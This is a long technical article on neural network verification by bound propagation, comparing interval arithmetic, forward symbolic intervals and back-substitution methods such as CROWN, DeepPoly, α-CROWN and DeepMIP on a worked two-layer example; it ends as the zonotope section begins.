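# Bounding deep neural networks with back-substitution, zonotopes and error-based symbolic intervals: precision and cost

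## Why bounds loosen with depth when neuron dependencies are dropped

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that proves statements about a trained network's outputs for every input in some set. Testing can only sample such a set, which normally contains infinitely many points. Most of the networks studied are feedforward, meaning that they compute their outputs in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear activation function. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

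Bound propagation is one of the less computationally demanding ways to get such a proof. Starting from the input set, it computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every neuron, layer by layer, ending with the outputs. If every output within those bounds satisfies the statement, the proof is complete. But the bounds can be much wider than the outputs' true range, and in a deep network they are often too wide to prove anything. Much of the excess width arises because the simplest methods treat the neurons of a layer as though they could vary independently, when they all depend on the same inputs.

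### The verification task

Under the rules of the field's annual competition, a verification instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The input condition is usually a box, which sets a separate lower and upper limit for each input, and the output condition is usually a set of linear inequalities.

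Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) explain in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* that checking a single inequality of this kind amounts to an optimisation problem. The property has the form w·f(x) + k ≤ 0, where f(x) is the vector of outputs and w and k are fixed. The problem is to maximise w·f(x) + k over the box. The property holds for every input in the box if the maximum is zero or less; otherwise, the input that attains the maximum is a counterexample.

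Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so tools usually begin by computing an upper bound on that maximum instead of the maximum itself. An upper bound of zero or less is enough to prove the property. If the bound is above zero, the network may violate the property or the bound may be loose, so the verifier has to split the problem into smaller ones and bound each of them, a procedure called branch and bound. Looser bounds tend to require more splits. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and branches where they are too loose. A bound must be valid before it is tight, and the competition's scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

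The standard example is local robustness, which Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. The input box contains every image obtained by moving each pixel of a correctly classified image up or down by at most ε. The network gives each class i a score y_i and picks the class with the highest score. If the correct class is t, the network is robust on this box when y_i − y_t stays below zero for every other class i. Each difference is linear in the outputs, so one can append it to the network as an extra linear row and bound it directly, which is better than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting.

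*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network to show how a true property can go unproven. The largest score difference over the input box is −0.3, so the network is robust. The simplest kind of bound propagation gives an upper bound of 0.6, so it cannot prove robustness.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

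That simplest kind is interval arithmetic. Each neuron carries two numbers, a lower and an upper bound. To cross a layer with weight matrix W, split W into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which does the same for the negative entries. Then

lower(z) = W⁺ lower(x) + W⁻ upper(x) + bias

upper(z) = W⁺ upper(x) + W⁻ lower(x) + bias

A negative weight swaps the roles of an input's lower and upper bounds, since the sum is smallest when that input is largest. ReLU never decreases, so an interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The computation takes little more work than evaluating the network a couple of times, and the result always contains the true range.

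Interval arithmetic often returns a range much wider than the set of values an expression can take. For example, x − x is always 0, but for x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic subtracts one copy of [0, 1] from another and returns [−1, 1]. Reaching −1 would require the first x to be 0 and the second to be 1. This looseness is called the dependency problem, and it arises when quantities computed from the same inputs are treated as if they could vary independently.

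*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives an example with two inputs, the distance p to an intruding aircraft and its angle of approach q. Two hidden neurons compute 2p + 3q and p + q, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the angle stays below 20 for p in [4, 6] and q in [1, 5]. Interval arithmetic bounds the hidden neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11], and therefore the output by [0, 22], which is too loose to prove the property. The output never reaches 22, because the first neuron equals 27 only when p and q are at their largest, and the second equals 5 only when they are at their smallest. Both hidden neurons are always positive here, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is exactly p + 2q, with range [6, 16].

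The rest of the comparison needs an example in which the ReLUs do matter, and which is still small enough to work by hand. The running network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output:

- inputs x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1]
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a = ReLU(z1) and b = ReLU(z2)
- z3 = a + b and z4 = a − b
- c = ReLU(z3) and d = ReLU(z4)
- y = c − d

The network's true output range is [0, 2]. Since a and b are never negative, c equals a + b, and y is the smaller of a + b and 2b. So y is never negative, and it is 0 when both inputs are 0. It is also at most 2, because a + b never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where a = 0 and b = 2.

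Interval arithmetic gives z1 and z2 the range [−2, 2], then a and b the range [0, 2], then z3 the range [0, 4] and z4 the range [−2, 2]. The resulting bounds are [0, 4] for c, [0, 2] for d and [−2, 4] for y. The interval for y is three times as wide as its true range. Reaching y = 4 would require a = b = 2, but a is 2 only where x2 = 1, and b is 2 only where x2 = −1. Reaching y = −2 would require d = 2 and c = 0, but d can be 2 only if a is 2, and c is at least a.

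### What depth does to intervals

The effect of depth is clearest with the ReLUs removed, because one can then compute each neuron's exact range and compare it with the interval bounds. Mao and colleagues do this for networks with only linear layers. For an input box of half-width ε, the exact half-widths of the output ranges are |W_L ⋯ W_1| ε, where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. Interval arithmetic gives |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε. The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel, whereas interval arithmetic prevents this cancellation by taking absolute values at every layer.

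Both hidden layers of the running network have the same weight matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Without the ReLUs, z3 would be 2·x1 and z4 would be 2·x2, both with range [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic would give [−4, 4] for each. If more of these layers were stacked, the exact half-width after 2k layers would be 2^k and the interval half-width would be 4^k, so after twenty layers the intervals would be 1,024 times too wide.

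Random weights behave much like that matrix. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact width divided by the interval width, so 1 is perfect and values near 0 are useless. They show that for two linear layers with random Gaussian weights, tightness falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons between them. With 500 neurons, it is about 0.056. For more layers, they prove that tightness falls at least exponentially with depth, by a factor of about this size for every two layers. Six such layers with at least 500 neurons between them would have a tightness of at most 0.056 cubed, or roughly 0.0002.

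These theorems cover linear networks before training, and some trained networks have tighter interval bounds. Mao and colleagues measured tightness on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255. After adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst perturbations that a search can find, tightness was 0.001. After training that minimises the interval bounds, it was 0.803, but accuracy fell from 81.2% to 63.0%. (They estimate tightness for very small boxes, where no ReLU changes its state, so the figures describe the weights more than any particular verification problem.) Training with verification in mind can therefore produce good interval bounds, but with lower accuracy. Someone who has to verify a finished network usually doesn't have this option and needs a method that keeps the dependencies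 between neurons.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

One remedy is to carry linear expressions in the inputs instead of numbers, as in the steering example, so that shared terms can cancel. Only the ReLUs complicate this. Suppose the value z that enters a ReLU has bounds [l, u]. The ReLU returns z if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0. In both cases the neuron is exactly linear and is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no single line describes it over the whole interval.

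Interval arithmetic keeps only the end points 0 and u. Any z in [l, u] may then go with any output in [0, u], and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), a paper on verified radio transmission, pictures the result as a full rectangle in which the relation between input and output is lost. A linear relaxation keeps part of that relation by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. The best upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u):

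ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The verifier α-CROWN optimises the slope α, whereas simpler methods fix it by a rule. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) identifies this optimisation as α-CROWN's key innovation.

If the lower line has the same slope as the chord, α = u/(u − l), the relaxation is parallel, and the two lines bound a strip of constant height −ul/(u − l). Kern and colleagues point out that zonotopes and error-based symbolic intervals can use only parallel pairs, whereas back-substitution can also use non-parallel ones. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) prove in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, the paper on ReluVal's successor Neurify, that no other pair of lines has a smaller maximum distance from the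 ReLU than the parallel pair.

Another natural measure of looseness is the area between the lines, and by that measure the best slope depends on where zero falls in the interval:

| Lower line | Area for [−1, 3] | Area for [−2, 2] | Area for [−3, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| uz/(u − l), parallel | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A common rule therefore picks slope 1 if u exceeds −l and slope 0 if −l exceeds u. In the middle column, u equals −l and the area is the same for every α, so the rule doesn't determine a slope. Both unstable neurons in the first layer of the running network are in this case. Kern and colleagues break ties in favour of slope 1. The running network uses slope 0, and the choice matters a good deal.

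Looseness also compounds in a second way, because each relaxation depends on l and u, which are themselves bounds computed from the earlier layers. If the bounds on a neuron widen from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4], the largest gap between the chord and the ReLU doubles from 1 to 2, and the larger gap carries into the next layer. Wider bounds also turn stable neurons into unstable ones. Mao and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the networks and perturbations in common use, so at least the first few layers tend to have little looseness. Larger input boxes will make more neurons unstable.

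### Forward symbolic intervals

ReluVal and Neurify put these pieces together in a single pass from the inputs to the outputs. Each neuron carries two linear functions of the inputs, lb(x) and ub(x), and its true value always lies between them. Crossing a weight matrix works as in interval arithmetic, with functions in place of numbers:

lb′(x) = W⁺ lb(x) + W⁻ ub(x) + bias

ub′(x) = W⁺ ub(x) + W⁻ lb(x) + bias

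At each ReLU the method needs numeric bounds to decide whether the neuron is stable and where to draw the lines. It computes them by concretisation, setting each input to the end of its range that gives the most extreme value. For example, the largest value of x1 + 2 over the box is 3, at x1 = 1. If an input has a negative coefficient, its lower end gives the maximum instead. Each input occurs only once in the function, so it cannot take both of its extreme values at the same time, whereas plain intervals can allow this.

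If every neuron is stable, the two functions stay equal to each other and to the function the network computes, and the final bounds are exact, as Wang and colleagues prove in the Neurify paper. The bounds loosen only at unstable neurons, which is also where the two verifiers differ.

For an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower function with 0, and it replaces the upper function with its maximum value if that function can be zero or negative. In the running network, this happens to both neurons of the first layer. The bounds on a and b become the interval [0, 2] and no longer refer to x1 and x2. The final output interval is [−2, 4], the same as with interval arithmetic.

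Neurify passes the functions through the relaxation instead. With the chord as upper line and 0 as lower line at ties, the pass over the running network goes as follows:

| Neuron | Lower function | Upper function | Bounds | Plain intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| b | 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| z3 | 0 | x1 + 2 | [0, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
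| z4 | −(x1 − x2)/2 − 1 | (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| c | 0 | x1 + 2 | [0, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| d | 0 | (x1 + x2)/4 + 3/2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | −(x1 + x2)/4 − 3/2 | x1 + 2 | [−2, 3] | [−2, 4] | [0, 2] |

The gain comes from z3. Adding the upper functions of a and b cancels x2, which lowers the upper bound on z3 from 4 to 3. The lower bound on z3 is 0, so c is stable and copies both of z3's bounding functions. The upper bound on y therefore improves too, but the lower bound on y is still −2.

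The published version of Neurify gives a slightly different answer for two reasons. First, it concretises the lower and upper functions separately and draws a line for each, which tightens the relaxation in deeper layers. Second, it uses parallel lines, so the lower line of a is (x1 + x2)/2, which falls as low as −1. The lower function of z3 then becomes x1, which can be negative, so c appears unstable even though a sum of two ReLUs can't fall below zero. The output range, calculated by hand, is [−2.5, 3]. Using slope 1 at every tie is worse still, giving a lower bound of −5 on y.

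A symbolic method can produce looser bounds than plain interval arithmetic. Wang and colleagues prove that ReluVal's symbolic bounds always lie inside the interval bounds, but this guarantee does not hold for methods that use slanted lower lines. Since both sets of bounds are valid, an implementation can fix this with little extra computation by computing both and keeping the tighter bound at each neuron.

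The relaxation still helps considerably on real networks. The Neurify paper reports average output widths for three small digit classifiers over 100 images and five sizes of perturbation. Plain intervals gave widths of 112, 230 and 1,271, and Neurify's symbolic relaxation gave about half that in each case: 52, 102 and 624. All three networks have only two hidden layers, so these results give little evidence of how the advantage changes with depth.

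### One neuron at two values

The lower bound on y does not change because neuron a enters it twice, through c at its lower line and through d at its upper line. The lower function of y is the lower function of c minus the upper function of d. The lower function of c is the sum of the lower lines of a and b, which is 0. The upper function of d comes from z4 = a − b, so it uses the upper line of a and the lower line of b.

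Concretisation then picks the worst input, x1 = x2 = 1, where the lower line of a gives 0 and the upper line gives 2. In the network, a is 2 and b is 0 at this input, so c and d are both 2 and y is 0. If a were 0 instead, c and d would both be 0, and y would still be 0. The bound of −2 appears only when a is taken as 0 in computing c and as 2 in computing d.

The problem with x − x recurs here for intermediate neurons. Writing bounds as functions of the inputs prevents an input from taking both its minimum and its maximum at once, but, as Kern and colleagues observe, an intermediate neuron can still take both its lower and upper lines at once. In their example, a neuron's two lines follow separate paths through several layers and meet only at the output. A deeper network has more neurons that must be relaxed and more paths on which their lines can separate and meet again, so the bounds loosen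 with depth much as interval bounds do, though they start out tighter.

The upper bound of 3, however, is loose because of the relaxation itself. It uses the upper lines of a and b and the lower line of d, which is 0, so it never uses both the upper and lower line of either a or b. At x1 = 1, the two upper lines add up to 3, although a + b is 2. With the same lines, tracking dependencies more precisely would not remove this excess.

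All three methods can remove the double use of a, so that the neuron cannot be at both of its lines at once. Back-substitution keeps a as a symbol in the bound on y until its occurrences through c and d have merged into one coefficient, and only then chooses a line for it. A zonotope describes a by one expression with an error term that c and d share, and that term can take only one value at a time. Error-based symbolic interval propagation keeps one linear equation for a and stores the possible deviation from it as a signed entry in a matrix, where the contributions through c and d can offset each other.

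## Carrying out a back-substitution pass

Back-substitution bounds one layer at a time, called the target layer. A pass expresses the target neurons in terms of the layer before them, then the layer before that, and so on until only the inputs remain. Working in this order removes the double use of neuron a in the running network.

### The steps of a pass

An upper bound on a target neuron takes five steps:

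1. Write the neuron as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus its bias.
2. Replace each output in the sum with one of its two lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper line. If the coefficient is negative, use the lower line, because a smaller output then makes the sum larger. A stable neuron needs no choice, since its two lines coincide.
3. Each line is a function of the value entering that ReLU, which is itself a weighted sum of outputs one layer earlier. Multiply out, and add up the coefficients of each earlier output.
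4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs are left.
5. Concretise.

A lower bound reverses the choice in step 2.

In the running network, z1 and z2 are already functions of the inputs, and both have bounds [−2, 2]. With slope 0 for the lower lines, as before, the relaxations of the first layer are

0 ≤ a ≤ z1/2 + 1

0 ≤ b ≤ z2/2 + 1

Both coefficients in z3 = a + b are positive, so its upper bound uses both upper lines and its lower bound uses both lower lines. In z4 = a − b, neuron b takes the opposite line to a:

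0 ≤ z3 ≤ z1/2 + z2/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

z4 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) − 0 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2

z4 ≥ 0 − (z2/2 + 1) = −(x1 − x2)/2 − 1 ≥ −2

These bounds, [0, 3] and [−2, 2], are the same as in the forward pass. Only one ReLU layer lies between the inputs and z3 or z4, so no neuron can reach them by two paths. The difference appears at the output. Neuron c is stable and equals z3, while d is unstable, with 0 ≤ d ≤ z4/2 + 1. The lower bound on y = c − d is then

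y ≥ z3 − z4/2 − 1

= (a + b) − (a − b)/2 − 1

= a/2 + 3b/2 − 1

≥ −1

and the upper bound is

y ≤ z3 − 0 = a + b ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Back-substitution therefore gives [−1, 3], where the forward pass gave [−2, 3] and the true range is [0, 2].

### The dependency that a pass keeps

Neuron a reaches y through c with coefficient 1 and through d with coefficient −1/2. The pass adds these coefficients to get 1/2 before choosing a line for a. Since 1/2 is positive, the lower bound uses only the lower line of a. In general, any single bound uses only one of each neuron's two lines, however many paths lead from that neuron to the target.

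This depends on finishing each layer before moving to the previous one. In their paper on *ConstraintFlow*, a programming language for writing verifiers such as DeepPoly, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) point out that substituting breadth-first can be more precise than substituting depth-first. In the running network, a pass that followed c all the way to the inputs before turning to d would get 0 for c and −(x1 + x2)/4 − 3/2 for −d. The minimum of their sum is −2, the same result as the forward pass.

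Sometimes a neuron cancels completely. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly, gives an example with the same two hidden layers as the running network but with outputs c + d + 1 and d. The goal is to prove that the first output always exceeds the second. Bounding the outputs separately gives [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives [−1, 5.5], which includes negative values and so doesn't prove the property. If the pass starts from the difference instead, d cancels before the pass needs a linear bound for it. This leaves c + 1, whose bounds of [1, 4] prove the property.

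### The pass in matrix form

An implementation bounds a whole layer in one pass, with one matrix row per target neuron. For layer k, let s_k be the vector of values entering the ReLUs and h_k the vector of values leaving them, so that

s_k = W_k h_{k−1} + v_k

h_k = ReLU(s_k)

where v_k holds the biases and h_0 is the input x. Two diagonal matrices hold the slopes of the lines for layer k: U_k those of the upper lines and R_k those of the lower lines. The vector τ_k holds the intercepts of the upper lines. An unstable neuron with bounds [l, u] has upper slope u/(u − l), intercept −ul/(u − l) and lower slope α. A stable neuron has both slopes equal to 1 or both equal to 0, and no intercept.

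To get upper bounds on target layer t, start with A = W_t and g = v_t. Then, for k = t − 1 down to 1, compute

B = A⁺ U_k + A⁻ R_k

g ← g + A⁺ τ_k + B v_k

A ← B W_k

At the end, s_t ≤ Ax + g for every input in the set. For lower bounds, U_k and R_k change places in the first line, and A⁻ τ_k replaces A⁺ τ_k in the second.

The lower bound on y starts with A = (1, −1). Crossing the second hidden layer gives B = (1, −1/2) and g = −1. Multiplying B by the weights gives A = (1/2, 3/2), the coefficients of a and b found above. Crossing the first hidden layer multiplies both coefficients by a lower slope of 0, which leaves only g = −1.

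Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, give this recursion for any activation that two lines can enclose, together with a closed form for the last step. Suppose the input set is an l_p ball, meaning all x within distance ε of a point x0 in the l_p norm. The largest value of row i over the ball is

A_i x0 + g_i + ε‖A_i‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

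and the smallest value has a minus sign before ε. For a box of half-width ε, p is infinite and q is 1, so the last term is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a Euclidean ball, p and q are both 2. The neuron z1 = x1 + x2, for example, has bounds ±2 on the box of half-width 1 and ±√2 on the disc of radius 1. Changing the shape of the input set in this way changes only the concretisation, and the rest of the pass stays as it is.

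### One pass for every hidden layer

The slopes and intercepts of layer k depend on the bounds of s_k, so the verifier needs those bounds before a pass can cross layer k. It therefore bounds each hidden layer in turn, starting with the one closest to the inputs. In the running network, the pass for z1 and z2 crossed no ReLU layer, the pass for z3 and z4 crossed one, and the pass for y crossed two. With L hidden layers, the passes take L(L + 1)/2 substitution steps in total, so the number of steps grows with the square of the depth.

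Forward intervals could supply the hidden bounds with less computation, but any extra width would loosen the relaxations. Stable neurons don't need a back-substitution pass, however, because tighter bounds can't improve their relaxations. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025) therefore run a fast forward pass first, then compute back-substituted bounds only for unstable neurons.

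The dependence on hidden bounds also rules out a direct formula for the largest ε that a verifier can certify. Both A and g change with ε, through every l and u in the network, so the bound is not linear in ε despite the term ε‖A_i‖_q. Zhang and colleagues find the largest value by binary search, repeating all the passes for each trial ε.

### The looseness that remains

Each substitution replaces a neuron with a line, so the expression can only get looser as the pass moves back. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that continuing can still tighten the final bound because the joint range of the new variables is known more exactly. In the running network, concretising y ≥ z3 − z4/2 − 1 at once, with z3 in [0, 3] and z4 in [−2, 2], gives a lower bound of −2. Rewriting z3 and z4 in terms of a and b first raises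 the bound to −1, because z3 and z4 can no longer take their worst values independently.

The remaining error in the lower bound comes from d. The bound reaches −1 when a and b are both 0. Then z4 and d are also 0, but the upper line of d gives 1. The upper bound of 3 combines the upper lines of a and b, as in the forward pass. The method draws the lines for each neuron separately, ignoring the values that other neurons in the layer can take at the same input.

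The pass also builds its relaxations from intervals computed in earlier passes, which may already be too wide. For example, the bound of 3 on z3 exceeds the true maximum of 2. This does no harm here because c is stable either way, but an overly wide interval would also loosen the relaxation of an unstable neuron.

### Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly

Three papers from 2018 and 2019 established the method, and for ReLU networks they differ mainly in the lower lines they allow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which uses only the parallel relaxation. The paper reports results similar in quality to those of methods based on linear programming, obtained at least two orders of magnitude faster. Because the two lines of every neuron have the same slope, the lower and upper expressions for a target have the same coefficients all the way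 back to the inputs and differ only by a constant.

Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction in CROWN. Their lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and their adaptive rule picks 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area, and 1 if they tie. On average over 100 images, the adaptive rule certified perturbations 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin did on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10. Computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as tanh, using chords and tangents as the lines. Zhang and colleagues put the extra computation at about 20%.

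DeepPoly uses the same minimum-area rule but takes slope 0 at ties. Singh and colleagues designed it to remain valid under floating-point rounding and to cover convolutional and max-pooling layers. They also explain why a pass keeps only one lower line per neuron, even though both 0 and z are valid lower lines for ReLU(z). If it kept both, z3 = a + b would have four lower bounds, one for each combination of lines, and an expression with m positive coefficients would have 2^m lower bounds.

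The two lines that bound a neuron can have different slopes because back-substitution stores them as separate inequalities and uses only one of them for each neuron in any one bound. A zonotope describes the neuron by a single expression with a single slope, so its two lines must be parallel.

Applied by hand to the running network, the three rules give quite different results:

| Rule | z3 | z4 | y |
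|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, slope 0 at ties | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| Fast-Lin, parallel lines | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] | [−2.25, 3.5] |
| CROWN, slope 1 at ties | [−2, 3] | [−3, 3] | [−4.5, 4.4] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |

All three relaxations of the first layer have the same area, so area can't explain the differences. With slope 1, the lower lines of a and b fall to −2, so z3 appears able to go negative. This makes c unstable and adds another relaxation. CROWN's bounds on y are then looser than the plain interval bounds of [−2, 4], which can also happen with forward symbolic intervals. The table can't be used to rank the methods, because exact ties should be rare in a trained network, and CROWN and DeepPoly choose the same slopes when there is no tie.

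### Choosing the lower slope

The minimum-area rule uses only one neuron's interval, but the best slope also depends on the neuron's coefficient when the pass reaches it and on how its line combines with the others. Hashemi, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021), in *OSIP*, compared fixed rules on networks from the first verification competition. On a two-layer digit classifier with perturbations of 0.02, the minimum-area rule gave an average output range of 0.29, against 0.44 when every unstable neuron had slope 0. At 0.05, the minimum-area rule gave the wider range, 6.61 against 3.33. Parallel lines gave wider ranges than both at each perturbation size, 0.58 at 0.02 and 12.53 at 0.05.

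A fixed rule also gives one answer and then stops. As *Beta-CROWN* (2021) puts it, CROWN and DeepPoly are fast but loose, and more running time cannot improve their bounds. α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced as the bounding step of a branch-and-bound verifier, turns extra time into tighter bounds by optimising the slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* sets out the procedure as follows:

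1. Compute initial intervals for every layer with interval arithmetic, and give each unstable neuron a starting slope.
2. Run the back-substitution passes for all layers.
3. Compute the gradient of the output bound with respect to the slopes, and move each slope a small way in the direction that tightens the bound.
4. Return any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearer end of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

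Any slope in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any iteration. DeepPoly corresponds to a single set of passes with its own choice of slopes and no gradient steps.

The slopes affect the hidden bounds as well as the final pass, and α-CROWN can optimise both to tighten the output bound. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) notes that this joint optimisation can give tighter bounds than a typical linear-programming verifier. This is possible because such a verifier normally takes the hidden bounds as fixed, so even its best answer is limited by the relaxations it has, which α-CROWN can change.

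In the running network, optimising the slopes can correct a bad choice but can't improve on DeepPoly's result. The bounds are [0, 3] on z3 and [−2, 2] on z4, and the lower lines of a, b and d have slopes α_a, α_b and α_d. The lower bound on y is then −1 − max(α_a, 3α_b), and the upper bound is 3 + α_d. Both are tightest when the slopes are 0, which gives [−1, 3] again. Changing the slopes doesn't remove the remaining excess, which comes from relaxing each neuron separately.

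For each ReLU layer, OSIP instead uses a solver to look for the lower slopes that jointly maximise the sum of the next layer's lower bounds after one substitution step. It solves a similar problem for the upper bounds, so a neuron's lower line can differ between the two. The problem is non-convex and hard to solve for large layers, so Hashemi and colleagues included only the next-layer neurons with the loosest bounds, 4 for fully connected networks and 200 for convolutional ones. On the running network, OSIP would choose slope 0 for a and b, since any positive slope loosens the bounds on z3 and z4. Unlike α-CROWN, OSIP optimises for the next layer only, so its slopes may not be the best for the output.

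In the experiments OSIP's average output ranges were never wider than those of the fixed rules, and sometimes less than half as wide, but it didn't always prove more properties:

| Network | Perturbation | OSIP range | OSIP proved | Minimum-area range | Minimum-area proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers | 0.02 | 0.32 | 21 | 0.99 | 21 |
| Digits, 6 layers | 0.02 | 159.71 | 17 | 161.21 | 18 |
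| Convolutional (Conv1) | 0.1 | 10.83 | 88 | 11.62 | 89 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | – | 899.73 | 3 | about 1,900 | 10 |

The last row covers 186 problems on 45 small networks. The mismatch is probably because a property depends on particular outputs or differences between them, while the reported range is an average over all outputs. Comparisons of verifiers should therefore include the number of proofs as well as the widths. OSIP also took 10 to 30 seconds per problem on the digit networks, while the fixed rules took 0.15 seconds or less.

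OSIP's best results came from a version of VGG16, an image classifier with about 290,000 ReLUs. With perturbations of 0.001, OSIP proved robustness for 9 of 10 images and DeepPoly for 5. At 0.002 neither proved robustness for any image, but OSIP's output range was 0.29 and DeepPoly's was 18.6. Part of this advantage may come from the handling of max-pooling rather than the slopes, since the two methods differed in both. OSIP rewrites each max-pooling operation as a series of ReLUs, whereas DeepPoly can replace the operation's upper bound with a constant.

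Gradient optimisation has since become the usual choice. Kouvaros and colleagues (2025) describe it as typical, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that α,β-CROWN runs α-CROWN before any branching. The joint source-channel coding paper, also from 2026, extends α-CROWN's choice of slopes to PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned slope m instead of setting them to zero. If m lies between 0 and 1, any line through the origin with a slope between m and 1 is a valid lower bound, and ReLU is the case m = 0.

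*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) still uses parallel lines, for networks with polynomial activations, and takes their slope from the secant through the ends of the curve. It splits the problem repeatedly to find which inputs can lead to a given set of outputs. With parallel lines, the gap between the lower and upper output functions is constant. It equals the sum, over all neurons, of the relaxation height times the size of the accumulated coefficient. In the running network under Fast-Lin's rule, a contributes 0.25 to this gap, b 1.25, c 0.75 and d 1, for a total of 3.25. These contributions show where a split would help most, which may justify a somewhat looser relaxation.

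### Minimising the accumulated error

Zelazny and colleagues keep the slopes and reduce the constant term. The upper line of a single ReLU touches the function at both ends of its interval, but a sum of such lines may not touch the sum of the ReLUs anywhere. They call such a sum a detached bound, and their example is the neuron z3 of the running network. The upper line of a is exact at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the input box, and the upper line of b is exact at the other two. At each corner, the line that is not exact is 1 too high. The sum of the two lines, x1 + 2, is therefore at least 1 too high over the whole box, so one can lower it to x1 + 1 and get the true maximum, z3 ≤ 2.

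Their method, DeepMIP, makes this correction at every substitution step. It writes the expression before the step as a linear function minus a relaxation error E, and uses

max(linear function − E) ≤ max(linear function) − min(E)

Ordinary back-substitution uses only the fact that E is never negative, so it takes min(E) = 0. DeepMIP computes the minimum with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which integer variables can represent exactly whether each ReLU is on or off. Each program contains only one layer of ReLUs, so it is much easier to solve than the original verification problem, but a neuron in layer k needs k programs.

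MiniMIP, the version tested, solves only the last program for each bound. Once the pass has reached the first hidden layer, MiniMIP optimises the weighted sum of first-layer ReLUs exactly over the input box instead of relaxing them. For the running network, this means maximising a + b, which gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum. The lower bound stays at −1. Full DeepMIP doesn't improve it either, because it finds the smallest error separately from the point that determines the bound. The error is 1 at that point, a = b = 0, but the smallest error is 0 because the upper line of d is exact when a = 2 and b = 0.

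Zelazny and colleagues tested MiniMIP on four digit classifiers with five or eight hidden layers. It proved 2,378 of 3,829 robustness problems. Their own implementation of α-CROWN, which used the same slope optimisation but no error minimisation, proved 1,087. PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes several neurons together, proved 2,183. MiniMIP took about 5.6 times as long as α-CROWN and 2.5 times as long as PRIMA.

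MiniMIP was built on the same α-CROWN code, so the comparison isolates the effect of the exact first layer, and the effect is large. The comparison is weaker evidence about α-CROWN as people normally run it, because all the experiments used CPUs and α-CROWN's main implementation runs on GPUs. MiniMIP's lead over PRIMA shrank with depth, from 77 problems to 36 on the networks with 100 neurons per layer and from 57 to 25 on those with 200. This would be expected if the relaxations MiniMIP keeps in all the later layers account for more of the looseness in the bounds as the network gets deeper.

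## Carrying out a zonotope pass

Back-substitution starts a new pass for every layer it bounds. A zonotope pass runs once, from the inputs to the outputs, and keeps one linear expression for each neuron. It prevents the double use of neuron a by giving a's relaxation error its own variable, which all later neurons share.

### Affine forms and linear layers

The expression for neuron i is an affine form, meaning a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms:

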